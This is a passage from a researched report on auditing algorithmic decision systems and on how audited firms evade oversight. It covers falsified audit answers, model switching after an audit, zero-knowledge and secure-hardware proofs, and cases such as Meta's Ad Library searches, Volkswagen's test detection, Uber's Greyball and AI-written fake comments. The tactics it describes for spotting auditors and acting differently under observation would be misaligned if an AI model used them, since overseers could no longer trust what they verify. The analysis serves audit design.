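(*D* − *ε* + √(2 ln(4/*δ*)/*n*<sub>min</sub>)) × *N*<sub>min</sub>

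answers, where *D* is the true gap in the candidate set and *N*<sub>min</sub> is the size of the smaller group there. This many false answers is sufficient, but the theorem doesn't show that it is necessary. A firm may do almost as well with fewer.

In the example, with equal groups and a 95% chance of passing, the square root is 0.21. Most regulators would not tolerate a gap that large. If the tolerance is 5 points, for example, a firm can't leave a 21-point margin below it, because even removing the gap completely leaves a margin of only 5 points.

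Suppose the true gap is 15 points and the tolerance is 5. The insurer falsifies 20 answers in an ordinary audit of 400 claims, and 150 in the oblivious audit to remove the gap. The chance of detection depends on the share of answers that are false, which rises only from 5% to 7.5%, so 20 concealed verification queries would catch the insurer 79% of the time instead of 64%. An insurer willing to fail the oblivious audit about half the time could falsify just 100 answers, which is again 5%, and would be no easier to catch than in the ordinary audit.

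### Tests and cost of the oblivious audit

Godinot and colleagues trained models on three datasets and measured the models' gaps, then used the formulas to calculate how many answers a firm would falsify and how often an auditor would notice. They set the tolerance at half the true gap and assumed the firm would fail to recognise 80% of the verification queries. The auditor read half the candidate set. The table shows five of their seven comparisons, with the ordinary audit first and the oblivious one second.

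| Data and groups | True gap | False answers | Detection with 20 queries | With 50 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit card default, by gender | 2.8 points | 38 / 152 | 9% / 17% | 20% / 36% |
| Credit card default, by education | 4.4 points | 27 / 107 | 6% / 12% | 15% / 27% |
| COMPAS reoffending records, by gender | 14.8 points | 20 / 79 | 21% / 37% | 44% / 68% |
| COMPAS reoffending records, by race | 16.4 points | 39 / 156 | 37% / 60% | 68% / 90% |
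| Hate speech posts, by language | 0.8 points | 7 / 26 | 0.6% / 1.1% | 1.5% / 2.8% |

Detection roughly doubles in most rows, but this depends heavily on the choice of tolerance. In all seven comparisons the safety margin was larger than the tolerance, so the firm removes its whole gap in the oblivious audit but hides only half of it in the ordinary audit. With a tolerance close to zero, the firm would have to hide nearly all of it in both audits, and the advantage would be small.

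Retrieval is fast. Reading one entry took about a millisecond from a 128-kibibyte database, which can hold a million yes-or-no answers, and 3.6 seconds from an eight-gibibyte one. These times exclude the preparation and running the model on every candidate case.

The insurer still knows the candidate set, and the protocol doesn't prove that its answers come from the model it uses for real claims. It could prepare fairer answers for all 2,000. Only the verification queries connect the audit to the service that customers get.

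### Switching models after an honest audit

A firm can also answer every audit question truthfully and then change its model. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024) considers a firm that must keep its answers the same on the audited cases, because the auditor could recheck them, but can change its answers on all others.

The result depends on how flexible the model is. A very flexible model can fit any combination of answers, so its decisions on 400 claims put no limits on its decisions on the rest. The researchers proved that, for such a model, no strategy for choosing cases protects against a later switch better than random sampling with the right number of cases from each group. The gap can be anywhere between −1 and 1, a range of 2, and each audited case narrows that range only slightly. If the regulator checks 10% of the rural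 claims and 10% of the urban ones, the range after a switch is still 2 − (0.1 + 0.1) = 1.8.

The theorem doesn't make random sampling useless. It remains a good way to measure the gap of a model that stays in place.

In tests on three datasets, the researchers compared the most accurate settings for each of four common types of model with the settings that made the model hardest to audit. Choosing the hardest-to-audit settings usually lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. But on the two larger datasets, models with the most accurate settings were fairly easy to audit. Firms that care only about accuracy may therefore be easy to check, but a dishonest firm can make its model harder to audit with little loss of accuracy.

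Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculated how much damage a switch can do. If *N* is the number of decisions that the firm could reverse to widen the gap, *B* is the number of audited cases and *s*<sub>max</sub> is the size of the larger group, a firm with a fully flexible model can always increase the gap by at least

(*N* − *B*)/*s*<sub>max</sub>.

Suppose the audited model accepts 80% of 5,000 rural claims and 80% of 5,000 urban ones. The insurer could widen the gap by refusing the 4,000 accepted rural claims and accepting the 1,000 refused urban ones, so *N* is 5,000. Even if the regulator audits the 1,000 most useful claims, the insurer can still raise the gap from zero to 0.80.

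A representative audit does worse by this measure, because it includes many claims that the insurer would have no reason to change. If the regulator samples equal numbers from each group and requires the gap in the sample to be within 0.05 of the model's true gap, the bound rises to about 0.90.

The bound assumes that the firm can deploy any model and doesn't care about accuracy, but in practice someone would notice if an insurer refused nearly every rural claim. When Verma and colleagues tested logistic regression and neural networks, the increases were consistently smaller than the bound. With logistic regression on the COMPAS data, auditing about 50 cases left very little room for manipulation. Their analysis covers only a single audit, and repeated checks would give the firm less freedom.

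### Seeing more than the decisions

The 2024 paper on flexible models concludes that regulators need more than black-box access. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, tested how much additional access would help. They trained 1,500 small models and simulated a developer that sometimes answered the auditor's query with the model's response to a different case. They then trained a detector to tell these substituted responses from honest ones.

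The detector did no better than chance when it saw only yes-or-no decisions, no matter how many queries or how much computing power it had. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, its average performance rose by 0.08 when it could also see the numerical score behind each decision. Access to the model's internal calculations added another 0.11, bringing the average to about 0.69, which is useful but far from reliable. More queries and computing power helped more than access did when the task was only to measure the parity gap of an honest developer's model.

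The models had only five inputs each, and the simulated developer passed on real internal values from the other case instead of inventing them. The detector also had no verification queries, so the result means only that an auditor can't tell that a plausible decision is false without something to compare it with. It doesn't rule out black-box audits catching some false answers.

### Proving that the audited model is the one in use

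Firms resist giving access to their models because it could expose trade secrets. Cryptographers have developed ways to prove facts about a model while keeping it hidden. The firm first publishes a commitment, a short code calculated from the model. The code reveals nothing about the model, but the firm can't later pass off a different model as the one it committed to. The firm then produces a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces others that a statement is true without revealing anything else. An insurer could prove, for example, that the committed model refused a particular claim.

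*FairProof* (2024) gives each customer a proof that their decision came from the same hidden model as everyone else's, and a certificate of how fair the model is in their case. *OATH* (Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi, 2024) reports that this took about four minutes per query for a neural network with 130 parameters. The system it proposes leaves most of the computation to a later audit. Customers give the auditor a commitment to the query they sent, so that the firm can't alter its records, and the auditor then demands proofs for a random sample of queries. Customers wait about a quarter of a second, and the audit takes under ten seconds per query for a model with 42.5 million parameters.

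*FairZK* (2025) calculates fairness from the model's parameters and summary information about the inputs, without using a specific dataset. It produced a proof for a model with 47 million parameters in 343 seconds. That model is tiny compared with a large language model, but far bigger than the weighted sums in the Kenyan experiment.

All of these schemes need the firm's cooperation, since only it can produce the proofs. Franzese and colleagues' system also needs customers to take part. If few patients or hospitals send commitments to the regulator, the insurer has more freedom to choose which claims appear in its records.

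In *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) found that six of nine recent certification schemes were at least partly vulnerable to a firm that sees the audit data before it commits to a model. Such a firm can give a valid proof that its model passes the audit, even if the model behaves quite differently on new cases. The researchers propose that the firm commit to its model before the auditor draws fresh cases, and then prove how the model performs on them.

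This takes a lot of data. Suppose the regulator wants an error rate of at most 5% and passes any model that makes up to 7% errors on 10,000 fresh claims. By the bound Luck and colleagues use, the chance of failing a model that meets the 5% standard is below one in 1,000, as is the chance of passing a model with a true error rate above 9%. To reject models with a true error rate above 7% just as reliably, the regulator would need 40,000 claims. Doctors would have to judge every claim, and the regulator couldn't safely reuse the claims once the insurer had seen them. An insurer that retrains its model every year would need a new commitment and a new audit each time.

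Secure hardware offers similar assurance. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes trusted execution environments, which are isolated areas of a computer where even the operating system can't read the data. The processor measures the code and data loaded there and signs a report. Outsiders can check the signature against the manufacturer's keys, a process called remote attestation.

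*Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes running the whole audit on such hardware. The firm loads its model, the auditor loads the test, and the hardware signs the result for a public register. Customers can then check that they are using the audited model. The firm has to run its everyday service on the same kind of hardware, and everyone has to trust the chip's maker.

Neither approach reveals how the firm chose its model. A firm can train many models and keep the one that best suits its interests. According to *Adversarial Multiplicity* (2026), auditors can miss this even if they have the training code and data, because running the code again produces the same model. The paper suggests combining such checks with pre-registration, in which the firm declares beforehand how it will choose a model.

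### A powerful regulator, one metric and one system

Godinot and colleagues assume that the regulator can impose its protocol on the firm, provided that the cost is reasonable. Journalists and patient groups have no such power, and a regulator has it only where the law requires firms to cooperate. The regulator also needs to control details such as the candidate set, which either side may propose in the oblivious audit. An insurer that proposes it could leave out the kinds of claims it treats worst, and the random sample would then miss them.

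Much of this research also measures fairness only by the demographic parity gap. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues call it the easiest fairness measure to manipulate, because it depends only on the model's decisions, not on whether they are right. An insurer could accept equal shares of rural and urban claims while refusing valid rural ones and accepting invalid rural ones instead. Equal shares might also be the wrong goal if rural patients are more seriously ill and more of their claims are valid. Godinot and colleagues show that their method extends to measures that take correctness into account, but the auditor then needs to know the right decision for each case.

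The last assumption is that the audited model also makes the real decisions. Verification queries test this directly if the auditor obtained the answers as an ordinary customer, and commitments and secure hardware can prove that the same model is in use. But staff may overrule the model, or ask rural hospitals for extra documents before a claim reaches it. An insurer could then prove that the certified model had accepted a patient's claim, even though an employee later refused to pay. To find such cases, the regulator would have to compare the model's decisions with the insurer's payment records.

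## Documented cases of misled regulators and auditors

Companies and campaigners have misled officials in several documented cases, often by recognising when they were being checked and behaving better during the check. Volkswagen used car software to do this and pleaded guilty. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, reportedly did something similar with searches for scam advertisements, but denies misleading anyone. Few of the cases involve an AI system that makes decisions about individuals, so they mainly show how overseers come to believe something false and how the truth comes out.

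| Case | Overseer | Status | Who exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's Ad Library, 2024 | Japanese regulators | Reported; Meta disputes that it was misleading | Journalists with internal documents |
| Volkswagen's emissions software | US environmental regulators | Established in law | University researchers |
| Uber's Greyball tool | City transport inspectors | Reported, then admitted | Employees and journalists |
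| Facebook's data for Social Science One | Academics | Error admitted, intent unproven | An academic user of the data |
| Facebook's 2020 election study | Academics | Change known, importance disputed | Other academics |
| Net neutrality comments, 2017 | US communications regulator | Official findings, with settlements | Citizens, journalists and a data scientist |
| Comments on California gas appliances, 2025 | Regional air regulator | Reported | Journalists |
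| AI-written planning objections in Britain, 2025 | Local councils | Reported | Journalists and a planning lawyer |

### Meta's Ad Library

The Ad Library is a public database of advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, searchable by keyword. In 2024, Japanese regulators were using it to see how well Meta kept out scams, including fraudulent investments and fake celebrity endorsements made with AI. Their searches would have suggested rapid progress. According to a Reuters investigation republished by Carrier Management (2025), Meta's staff eventually found fewer than 100 scam advertisements in a week, and none in the last four days of the effort. A prominent legislator publicly welcomed the decline.

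Staff at Meta identified the keywords and celebrity names that people in Japan used most often to find scams in Meta's ad library. They ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the advertisements that looked fraudulent, both from the library and from Meta's platforms. Internal documents described the aim as making problematic content "not findable" for "regulators, investigators, and journalists".

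Godinot and colleagues use the case to argue for audits that hide the auditor's queries. They describe the keywords as the regulators' own, while Reuters attributes them to Japanese users of the library in general. But a later document described keyword lists for other countries as "meant to mimic what regulators may search for".

The searches were a check on a partly automated decision rule. Meta's software estimates how likely each advertiser is to be committing fraud. It bans only those it is at least 95% certain about and charges other likely scammers higher prices, according to Reuters reporting quoted in the County of Santa Clara's *Complaint for Violations of the False Advertising Law* (2026). Deleting the advertisements that the searches find does not change that rule. Suppose, hypothetically, that a platform carries 10,000 scam advertisements and 500 of them match the regulator's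 keywords. If staff delete those 500, the regulator finds none, but 9,500 remain on the platform.

Meta also changed the library itself so that searches showed only active advertisements by default, which hid those it had already blocked. Its systems also began to rescreen every advertisement that appeared in a new search. Rescreening removes some real scams, but it gives the advertisements an auditor looks at a check that others may not get. The auditor's sample then looks cleaner than the platform, even if nobody at Meta knows who is searching.

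Meta had a strong financial reason to satisfy the regulators because it feared that Japan would make it verify every advertiser's identity. Its staff estimated that doing this worldwide would cost about $2 billion and could reduce its revenue by up to 4.8%, or about $7.9 billion on 2024 figures. Japan did not impose the requirement, but that doesn't prove that the clean searches were the reason.

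The case became public because Reuters obtained internal documents from several sources. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, replied that removing scam advertisements from the library was not misleading, because Meta also removed them from its platforms. He said that fewer scams in the library meant fewer scams overall, and that user reports of scams had fallen by 50% in a year.

The deletions were real enforcement, as Stone says, but fewer scams in the library are good evidence of fewer scams overall only if staff don't choose which ones to delete by predicting the searches. User reports are an imperfect measure too. According to an internal document from 2023 cited by the County of Santa Clara, Meta rejected or ignored 96% of valid scam reports. People may stop reporting scams if nothing happens.

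Taiwan's approach didn't depend on searches. It required Meta to verify all advertisers and threatened a $180,000 fine for each unverified scam advertisement, and Meta complied. The Taiwanese government says investment scam advertisements then fell by 96%. Meta's own tests found that verification immediately reduced scam advertisements by up to 29% in the places that required it. The two figures measure different things, and Taiwan had also introduced its own scanning system and a public reporting portal. Meta's staff found that many of the blocked advertisements ran in other countries instead.

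### Official action against Meta in 2026

Only one of the main official actions in 2026 directly addressed the Ad Library searches. In May, Santa Clara County in California sued Meta for false advertising and unfair competition, and described the searches as a strategy "to mislead and stall regulators". The county argues that Meta removed the scams regulators were likely to see without blocking the advertisers behind them. Its complaint relies on the Reuters report for this point, so it is not independent confirmation.

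Rhode Island sued Meta in October. Stanciuc (2026), in *Rhode Island sues Meta, alleging it profits from scam ads*, reports that the state easily found scams in the Ad Library, including more than 2,000 versions of an advertisement that promised to reverse Alzheimer's disease. If so, the library is still useful to investigators whose searches Meta hasn't anticipated.

On 3 December, the European Commission announced that it had preliminarily found that Meta failed to properly assess and reduce the risk of scam advertisements (*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The announcement doesn't mention the searches. It suggests advertiser verification as one remedy, which Meta had tried to avoid in Japan. Meta can still respond. If the Commission confirms its view, it can fine Meta up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover, or about $12 billion based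 on 2025 revenue.

Japan still relied on requests in August, when its authorities asked five companies to strengthen identity checks and report how many fraudulent advertisements they had removed (MLex, *Japan asks Google, Meta, TikTok, others to tighten anti-fraud measures*, 2026). The companies produce these counts themselves, and a high count could mean either good enforcement or many scams. In November, a Tokyo court dismissed a suit against Meta over fake advertisements (*Tokyo Court Dismisses Suit against Meta over Fake Ads*, 2026).

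### Two precedents from before current AI

Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to detect US regulators' laboratory emissions tests. The software, which followed fixed instructions and did not learn from data, recognised a test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, the speed and how long the engine had run, and then switched the emissions controls fully on. Regulators therefore saw emissions within the legal limits, but on the road the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency. This let Volkswagen sell the cars as clean without paying for controls that worked all the time.

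The discovery began when researchers at West Virginia University used portable instruments to measure cars' emissions on ordinary roads for the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group. Volkswagen gave regulators technical excuses for more than a year and admitted the deception in September 2015, after the regulators threatened not to approve its next models. Of the cases here, this is the most firmly established in law. Volkswagen pleaded guilty in 2017 to conspiracy, obstruction of justice and importing goods by false statements, and paid a $2.8 billion criminal penalty.

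Uber used a tool called Greyball to evade city inspectors. In late 2014, Uber was operating in Portland, Oregon, without the city's permission, and inspectors tried to book rides to catch its drivers. Uber had picked out likely officials using clues such as frequent use of the app near government offices and payment cards linked to police credit unions. Greyball showed these users cars that didn't exist or prevented them from getting a ride, so Uber could keep operating and its drivers avoided fines.

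*The New York Times* revealed Uber's Greyball tool in March 2017, using documents and interviews with current and former employees. Uber first defended the tool as protection against people who broke its terms of use, but said days later that it would stop using Greyball against local regulators. Portland's investigation found that the tool had blocked 29 ride requests. The US Justice Department opened a criminal investigation, but no conviction followed.

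In the Greyball case, Uber identified Portland inspectors who were posing as ordinary customers. A company could identify an auditor who submits verification queries as a customer in the same way. To test a claims model with such queries, an insurance regulator would need accounts, addresses and payment details that the insurer couldn't connect to the regulator.

### Two research audits in which intent is unproven

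Academics who study a platform also depend on what it gives them, and an honest mistake can mislead them as badly as a lie. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues cite two projects with Facebook as examples of auditors seeing something different from how a platform operated. There is no proof that Facebook meant to deceive anyone in either case.

The first project was Social Science One, a partnership that gave researchers data on the links people saw and shared on Facebook. The data left out about half of US users, those whose activity gave no clear sign of their political views, but the researchers believed it covered all of them. The omission could have made Facebook's users look more politically engaged than they were, which was unlikely to help a company that critics accused of dividing the public.

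Fabio Giglietto, a researcher at the University of Urbino, noticed in 2021 that the figures did not match a report Facebook had published. Facebook admitted the error, blamed a technical fault, apologised and said it would correct the data. Researchers had already spent many months on studies that they then had to redo or check. A mistake is more likely than a deliberate attempt to remove half of Facebook's users from the data, because the company would have been careless to publish figures that revealed it.

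In the second project, researchers from universities and Meta randomly assigned some Facebook users to a chronological feed around the time of the 2020 US election. A comparison group kept the usual feed, in which an algorithm chooses and orders the posts. The researchers reported in *Science* in 2023 that three months of the chronological feed had no significant effect on political polarisation. People with the chronological feed also saw more content from untrustworthy sources, which made the algorithm look fairly good.

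During the study, however, Meta introduced emergency measures to limit misinformation around the election. Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues, who had no part in the study, argued in a 2024 letter to *Science* that the "usual" feed in the study therefore differed from Facebook's normal one. They estimated that the share of views going to misinformation had fallen by about a quarter. If they are right, readers who applied the result to Facebook's normal algorithm got too favourable a picture of it, which benefited Meta.

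The researchers stood by their findings and replied that they had already acknowledged in the paper that a different algorithm could have produced different results. Because the study assigned users at random, the comparison is still valid for the feed Facebook was running at the time. The dispute is over whether it also applies to ordinary months.

Meta had an obvious public reason to reduce misinformation before an election. Godinot and colleagues say the algorithm changed "without notice", which is too strong because Meta had announced some of the measures. An auditor can still protect against changes like these, without having to prove bad faith, by requiring the company to log and date every change to the system during the audit.

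### The net neutrality comments

US agencies usually have to invite public comments before they change a rule, so anyone can try to mislead them by submitting comments from invented people. In 2017, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proposed to repeal net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic equally. The proposal drew more than 22 million comments, which looked like an enormous public response on both sides.

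The New York Attorney General reported in 2021 that nearly 18 million of the public comments the US Federal Communications Commission received in 2017 on repealing its net neutrality rules were fake. Broadband companies funded a campaign that produced more than 8.5 million fake comments in favour of repeal, at a cost of $4.2 million, or about 50 cents each. The campaign hired marketing firms to find real supporters, but several firms instead attached comments to names and addresses they already had. A 19-year-old student used software to submit another 7.7 million comments against repeal under invented names.

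The marketing firms gained most directly, because they were paid for support they had not gathered. The broadband companies got the appearance of public backing, but the Attorney General did not find that they knew about the fraud. Their own contractors may have deceived them.

Journalists, the data scientist Jeff Kao, and people who found their names on comments they had never written helped expose the fraud. Kao found about 1.3 million comments that appeared to come from a single template, with different synonyms in each sentence. The FCC repealed the rules in December 2017 and said it had relied on the substance of comments, not their number. In 2021, three of the marketing firms agreed to pay $4.4 million, and in 2023 three more agreed to pay $615,000. These are official findings and settlements, not trial verdicts.

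### Comments written with AI

Language models make it easy to word every false comment differently. In 2019 Max Weiss, a student at Harvard, submitted 1,001 comments written by GPT-2, an early language model, to a federal website about a health insurance proposal in Idaho. They made up more than half of all the comments. People he tested did no better than guessing when they tried to tell them from human comments. He then told the agency, which removed them.

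In 2025, the air quality regulator for the Los Angeles area received more than 20,000 comments opposing rules its board was considering to discourage the sale of gas furnaces and water heaters. The *Los Angeles Times* reported in 2026 that the comments came through CiviClick, a company that sells an AI-powered campaigning platform. When the regulator's staff contacted a small number of the supposed senders, at least three said they had not sent comments.

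Gas suppliers and appliance makers stood to benefit, though that doesn't prove that any of them paid for the campaign. The board rejected the rules seven to five, so two changed votes would have reversed the result. But three denials don't show how many of the other comments were false, or whether the comments persuaded any board members.

AI can also mislead officials when the sender is real and sincere. In November 2025, *The Guardian* described Objector, a British service that charges £45 to examine a planning application and draft an objection. Its customers use it lawfully to express their own views. But a planning lawyer told the newspaper that his firm had seen AI-written objections citing earlier cases that did not exist. A councillor who relied on such a case could make a bad decision.

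These comments can mislead an official about how many people hold an opinion, who they are, or what the facts and law are. They can also defeat the software that agencies often use when they receive thousands of comments. It groups near-identical texts so that staff can read one example from each group, which works well for form letters but badly when every comment is worded differently.

Suppose an agency receives 1,000 genuine comments, 800 of them in favour of a rule. A campaign then sends 10,000 copies of one letter against it. The software counts the copies as one text, so support stays at about 80%. If a language model rewrites the letter 10,000 times, the software may count each version separately, and support appears to fall to about 7%. A program that summarises the comments' main arguments could make the same mistake. If the agency also trains its next sorting program on these records,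 the false comments become poisoned training data.

Checking identities helps more than trying to detect AI writing, because an honest person may use a language model to write a clear comment and a dishonest campaign can pay people to write false ones. A regulator could contact a random sample of the people named as senders. If 5% of the comments used the names of people who had not consented, and all 100 people in a sample replied honestly, the regulator would have about a 99% chance of finding at least one such comment. Invented people can't reply, so the regulator would also have to investigate the senders it could not reach.

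### What exposed cases reveal

Volkswagen and Uber built systems that recognised an overseer and then behaved differently, and neither system required an advanced AI model. Meta got a similar result with ordinary staff and a list of keywords, if Reuters described its documents accurately.

The decisive evidence usually came from outsiders or the organisation's own employees, rather than from the overseer's routine checks. Researchers tested Volkswagen's cars on real roads, employees talked about Greyball, and Giglietto compared two sets of figures that should have agreed. In China, a change of equipment showed that local officials had probably under-reported air pollution. Each discovery relied on information that the organisation under scrutiny had not prepared for the overseer.

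The cases can't show how common such deception is, and they probably over-represent large companies, which have more employees who might leak a document and give journalists more reason to investigate. If two people at a small vendor gave a regulator hand-picked claims, they might leave no written record, and no reporter might look for one. Overseers may also catch some attempts and settle them privately, so the public cases may make routine checks look less effective than they are.

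## Legal arguments about secrecy, disclosure and legitimate gaming

Agencies and companies often refuse to publish a decision rule, arguing that people would game it. Legal scholars have found that this argument holds in fewer situations than those agencies and companies suggest. It is strongest when affected groups write the records themselves, as hospitals do. The scholars also disagree about how much gaming is harmful, and every alternative to secrecy has drawbacks. Their work relies more on examples and reasoning than on measurement.

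### The argument for secrecy

The US tax authority scores returns to decide which to audit, and keeps the formula and the scores secret. Judges have accepted that releasing the scores could help people avoid audits. The FBI has resisted discussing its phone-tracking equipment in court because suspects might develop countermeasures. When a consumer group tried to obtain the scoring models of several large insurers, the companies successfully argued that the models were trade secrets and that confidentiality served the public. Cofone and Strandburg (2019), in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, collect these examples and note that people who defend secrecy this way rarely weigh the harm from gaming against the benefits of disclosure.

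The argument has four premises:

1. Disclosure tells people which proxies the rule uses.
2. People can change those proxies.
3. The changes lead to wrong decisions.
4. Secrecy prevents this.

In the claims example, hospitals that knew how much a malnutrition code was worth would add it to more records, and the insurer would overpay.

### Disclosure doesn't have to reveal everything

Cofone and Strandburg reply to the first premise with a hypothetical tool for parole decisions. The parole board wants to know whether a prisoner would commit a violent crime if released. The tool instead predicts whether the prisoner would be rearrested, because the available data record arrests. It bases the prediction on features from official databases, such as past arrests, employment and behaviour in prison.

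Disclosing that the tool predicts rearrest does not help a prisoner cheat, because the designer chose what it predicts. It also lets the public ask whether rearrest is a fair substitute for violence, since police may arrest people in some neighbourhoods for minor offences or for nothing at all. Naming the databases helps prisoners find mistakes in their records, and rarely helps them falsify anything.

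The features and the formula that combines them are more useful to someone who wants to game the tool. But a list of features without their weights may not show which changes are worth making. Cofone and Strandburg say that Canadian banks disclose the factors in their mortgage decisions, such as income, employment and savings, without visible gaming. They give no data for this, and the lack of visible gaming probably depends on the banks checking what applicants tell them.

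### Many proxies are hard to change

People can't change some features even if they know a model uses them. A short applicant for a job stocking shelves can't grow taller after learning that the employer's software considers height. Other features can be changed, but doing so isn't worthwhile. If an airport screening model flags people who buy tickets with cash at the last minute, drug smugglers could book two weeks ahead by credit card, but this would leave a record and might not suit the way they work.

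Cofone and Strandburg add that a complex model is harder to game than a simple one, even if it uses many features that are easy to change. People would have to understand how the features interact and change several at once. They consider false data a minor problem, because decision-makers can get their information from third parties and few people can hack into a database.

This is the weakest part of their case when the affected group is an organisation. Hospitals write their own diagnosis codes, and Colombian officials controlled the answers that determined poverty scores, so neither had to hack into anything. A hospital chain that submits thousands of claims can also vary one code at a time and see what the insurer pays, so it doesn't need to understand the whole formula.

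### Some changes make decisions better

Someone who learns that lenders value prompt payment may start paying bills on time and become a safer borrower. Cofone and Strandburg don't count this as harmful gaming, because the borrower now deserves the better score.

More controversially, they argue that deceiving a model can correct its mistakes. Suppose the board's policy is to release anyone who is unlikely to be violent. A prisoner with a drug addiction may be likely to be rearrested for a drug offence but not for violence. By hiding the addiction, the prisoner deceives the tool but gets the decision the board intended under its policy. Similarly, a job applicant might use a different name to avoid racial bias that a model has learned from past hiring.

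### Secrecy has alternatives and can fail

A decision-maker can often choose a better proxy instead of hiding a bad one. In another of Cofone and Strandburg's examples, a software company screens applicants by their subscriptions to computer magazines. Anyone who knows this can subscribe just to pass the screen. If the company uses grades in software engineering courses instead, it can publish the criterion and check transcripts with the university, and applicants have a reason to learn the subject.

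Decision-makers may also prefer secrecy because it can hide bias, careless design or a weak proxy from supervisors and the public. Even a sincere warning about gaming may give them a convenient reason to withhold information. An insurer that says its formula would be easy to exploit is also admitting that the formula depends on information hospitals can manipulate.

Secrecy can even increase errors. In *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025), Shao, Xie and Yang analyse a decision-maker who keeps updating a hidden rule while people respond to a weighted average of its past versions. In the worst case, the decision-maker makes several times as many mistakes as it would if it published each version. The increase depends on how long people remember old versions and on how many different records people can alter to look the same. Secrecy probably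 has this effect because the decision-maker learns less about the current rule from a mistake when people were responding to earlier ones.

This is a worst-case theorem, so it doesn't show that secrecy usually backfires. In the Kenyan phone experiment, secret rules were more accurate than published ones.

### A test for harmful gaming

Cofone and Strandburg conclude that disclosure seriously increases the risk of harmful gaming only if four conditions hold. The proxy must be loosely connected to what the decision-maker cares about. People must be able to change the features that the disclosure concerns. The changes must be worthwhile after counting all their drawbacks, and they must improve the score without making the person more deserving.

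The table applies the test to three of their examples and to the claims model.

| What the decision-maker discloses | Loose proxy? | Can people change it? | Worth the cost? | Person no more deserving? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Height counts towards a job stocking shelves | Partly | No | No | Not applicable |
| Prompt payment counts towards a loan | No | Yes | Often | No |
| Magazine subscriptions count towards a software job | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
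| Diagnosis codes raise a hospital's payment | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the code is false |

The claims model nearly meets all four conditions, so the insurer has reason to worry about publishing its weights. It has much less reason to hide what the model predicts or where the training data came from. Cofone and Strandburg note that the benefits of disclosure may outweigh the harm from gaming even when all four conditions hold.

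### Gaming and countermeasures in credit and hiring

*The Algorithm Game* (Bambauer and Zarsky, 2018) describes gaming as much more common. It identifies four tactics: avoiding the system, changing one's behaviour, supplying false information, and flooding the system with misleading data. Decision-makers respond by collecting more data, making the model more complex, changing it often, using traits that are hard to alter, or revealing less.

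In Bambauer and Zarsky's credit example, a lender or insurer uses data from phones and fitness trackers to estimate risk. Customers might leave their phones at home when they visit a casino, or put their trackers on their dogs. A group could falsely register visits to places that the model treats as risky, so that such visits no longer help predict risk. Companies respond by hiding their formulas and improving their sensors. According to Bambauer and Zarsky, Fitbit's efforts to defeat cheats also helped honest users by reducing accidental overcounting of steps.

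In the hiring example, employers use online tests and applicants' social media profiles. Applicants can practise for the test without gaining relevant skills, or keep a dull public profile and a private one for friends. Employers can then change the tests and search more sources. But an applicant who avoids embarrassing public posts may have good judgment, and the dull profile would then be accurate evidence of it.

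The two pairs of scholars disagree partly about what counts as gaming. Bambauer and Zarsky count it as gaming when home buyers start using credit cards and paying them off only to build a credit history. Cofone and Strandburg would probably call this a real improvement if it made the buyers more reliable.

### Four values in conflict

Bambauer and Zarsky assess gaming by its effects on four values, and deliberately don't rank them:

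- **Accuracy** usually falls. If dangerous prisoners learn the answers that a psychological test rewards, parole decisions based on it could become almost random. But a gamed rule may still be more accurate than the alternative, since people who make decisions without a formula also rely on imperfect proxies.
- **Fairness in distribution** suffers when only some people can game a rule. Card users who know that a lender tracks purchases can buy alcohol with cash, but that information tends to appear on specialist websites. People who refuse to lie are also at a disadvantage.
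- **Efficiency** falls because both sides spend time and money on gaming and on preventing it, even if decisions end up no less accurate.
- **Autonomy** is the value that most clearly favours gaming, because people gain some control over how others judge them.

Countermeasures against gaming can also harm people who are not gaming the system. Suppose a college gives preference to under-represented groups and lets applicants decline to state their race. If many white applicants decline to hide information that would not help them, the college may start treating everyone who declines as white. A minority applicant who declined for privacy would then lose the preference.

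### When gaming is defensible

Resistance is easiest to justify when the rule is unjust. Bambauer and Zarsky argue that hiding from the police can serve the public when a state uses criminal law to persecute a group. They also describe gaming as a form of protest. In 2016, more than a million Facebook users registered their location as Standing Rock, where people were protesting against a pipeline, amid rumours that police were using Facebook to identify protesters.

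They limit their analysis to rules that use lawful and presumably ethical factors, so they don't settle what people may do about discriminatory rules. Cofone and Strandburg's example of the applicant who changes their name addresses that case more directly.

The main objection to gaming is that it harms other people. Suppose an employer interviews the 100 highest scorers out of 1,000 applicants, and 30 people get onto the list through coaching that teaches them nothing about the job. Thirty others lose interviews they would have had. Bambauer and Zarsky say that people who don't game a system subsidise those who do.

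The objection is weaker if the rule was already giving interviews to the wrong people. Suppose the employer's model marks down everyone from one district, and this wrongly excludes 40 applicants who belong in the top 100. Ten of them give a false address in another district and get interviews. If the scores are otherwise accurate, these ten displace the ten lowest scorers on the list, who were there only because of the bias. The ten have a reasonable defence, but the other 30 are still excluded, perhaps because they were more honest or didn't know about the bias, whereas changing the rule would help all 40. The false addresses also leave the employer with less evidence that its model is unfair.

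Officials sometimes game a rule on behalf of others. Engstrom (2024), in *The Automated State*, reports that social workers have learned to game child-protection tools, either out of concern for families or because they resent being treated as data-entry clerks. The first motive is more sympathetic, but if a social worker misjudges a family, a child may be harmed.

Lawmakers can sometimes remove the reason to game a rule. The US Affordable Care Act stopped health insurers from charging sick people more, so customers could no longer get a lower price by appearing healthy. Healthy people pay more as a result, but the law imposes that cost openly.

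### Gaming in US federal agencies

Engstrom, Ho and colleagues (2020) surveyed 142 US federal departments and agencies for *Government by Algorithm* and found that 45% had experimented with AI. They expected gaming to be a problem across many of these uses, although their main examples are risks rather than documented attacks on AI.

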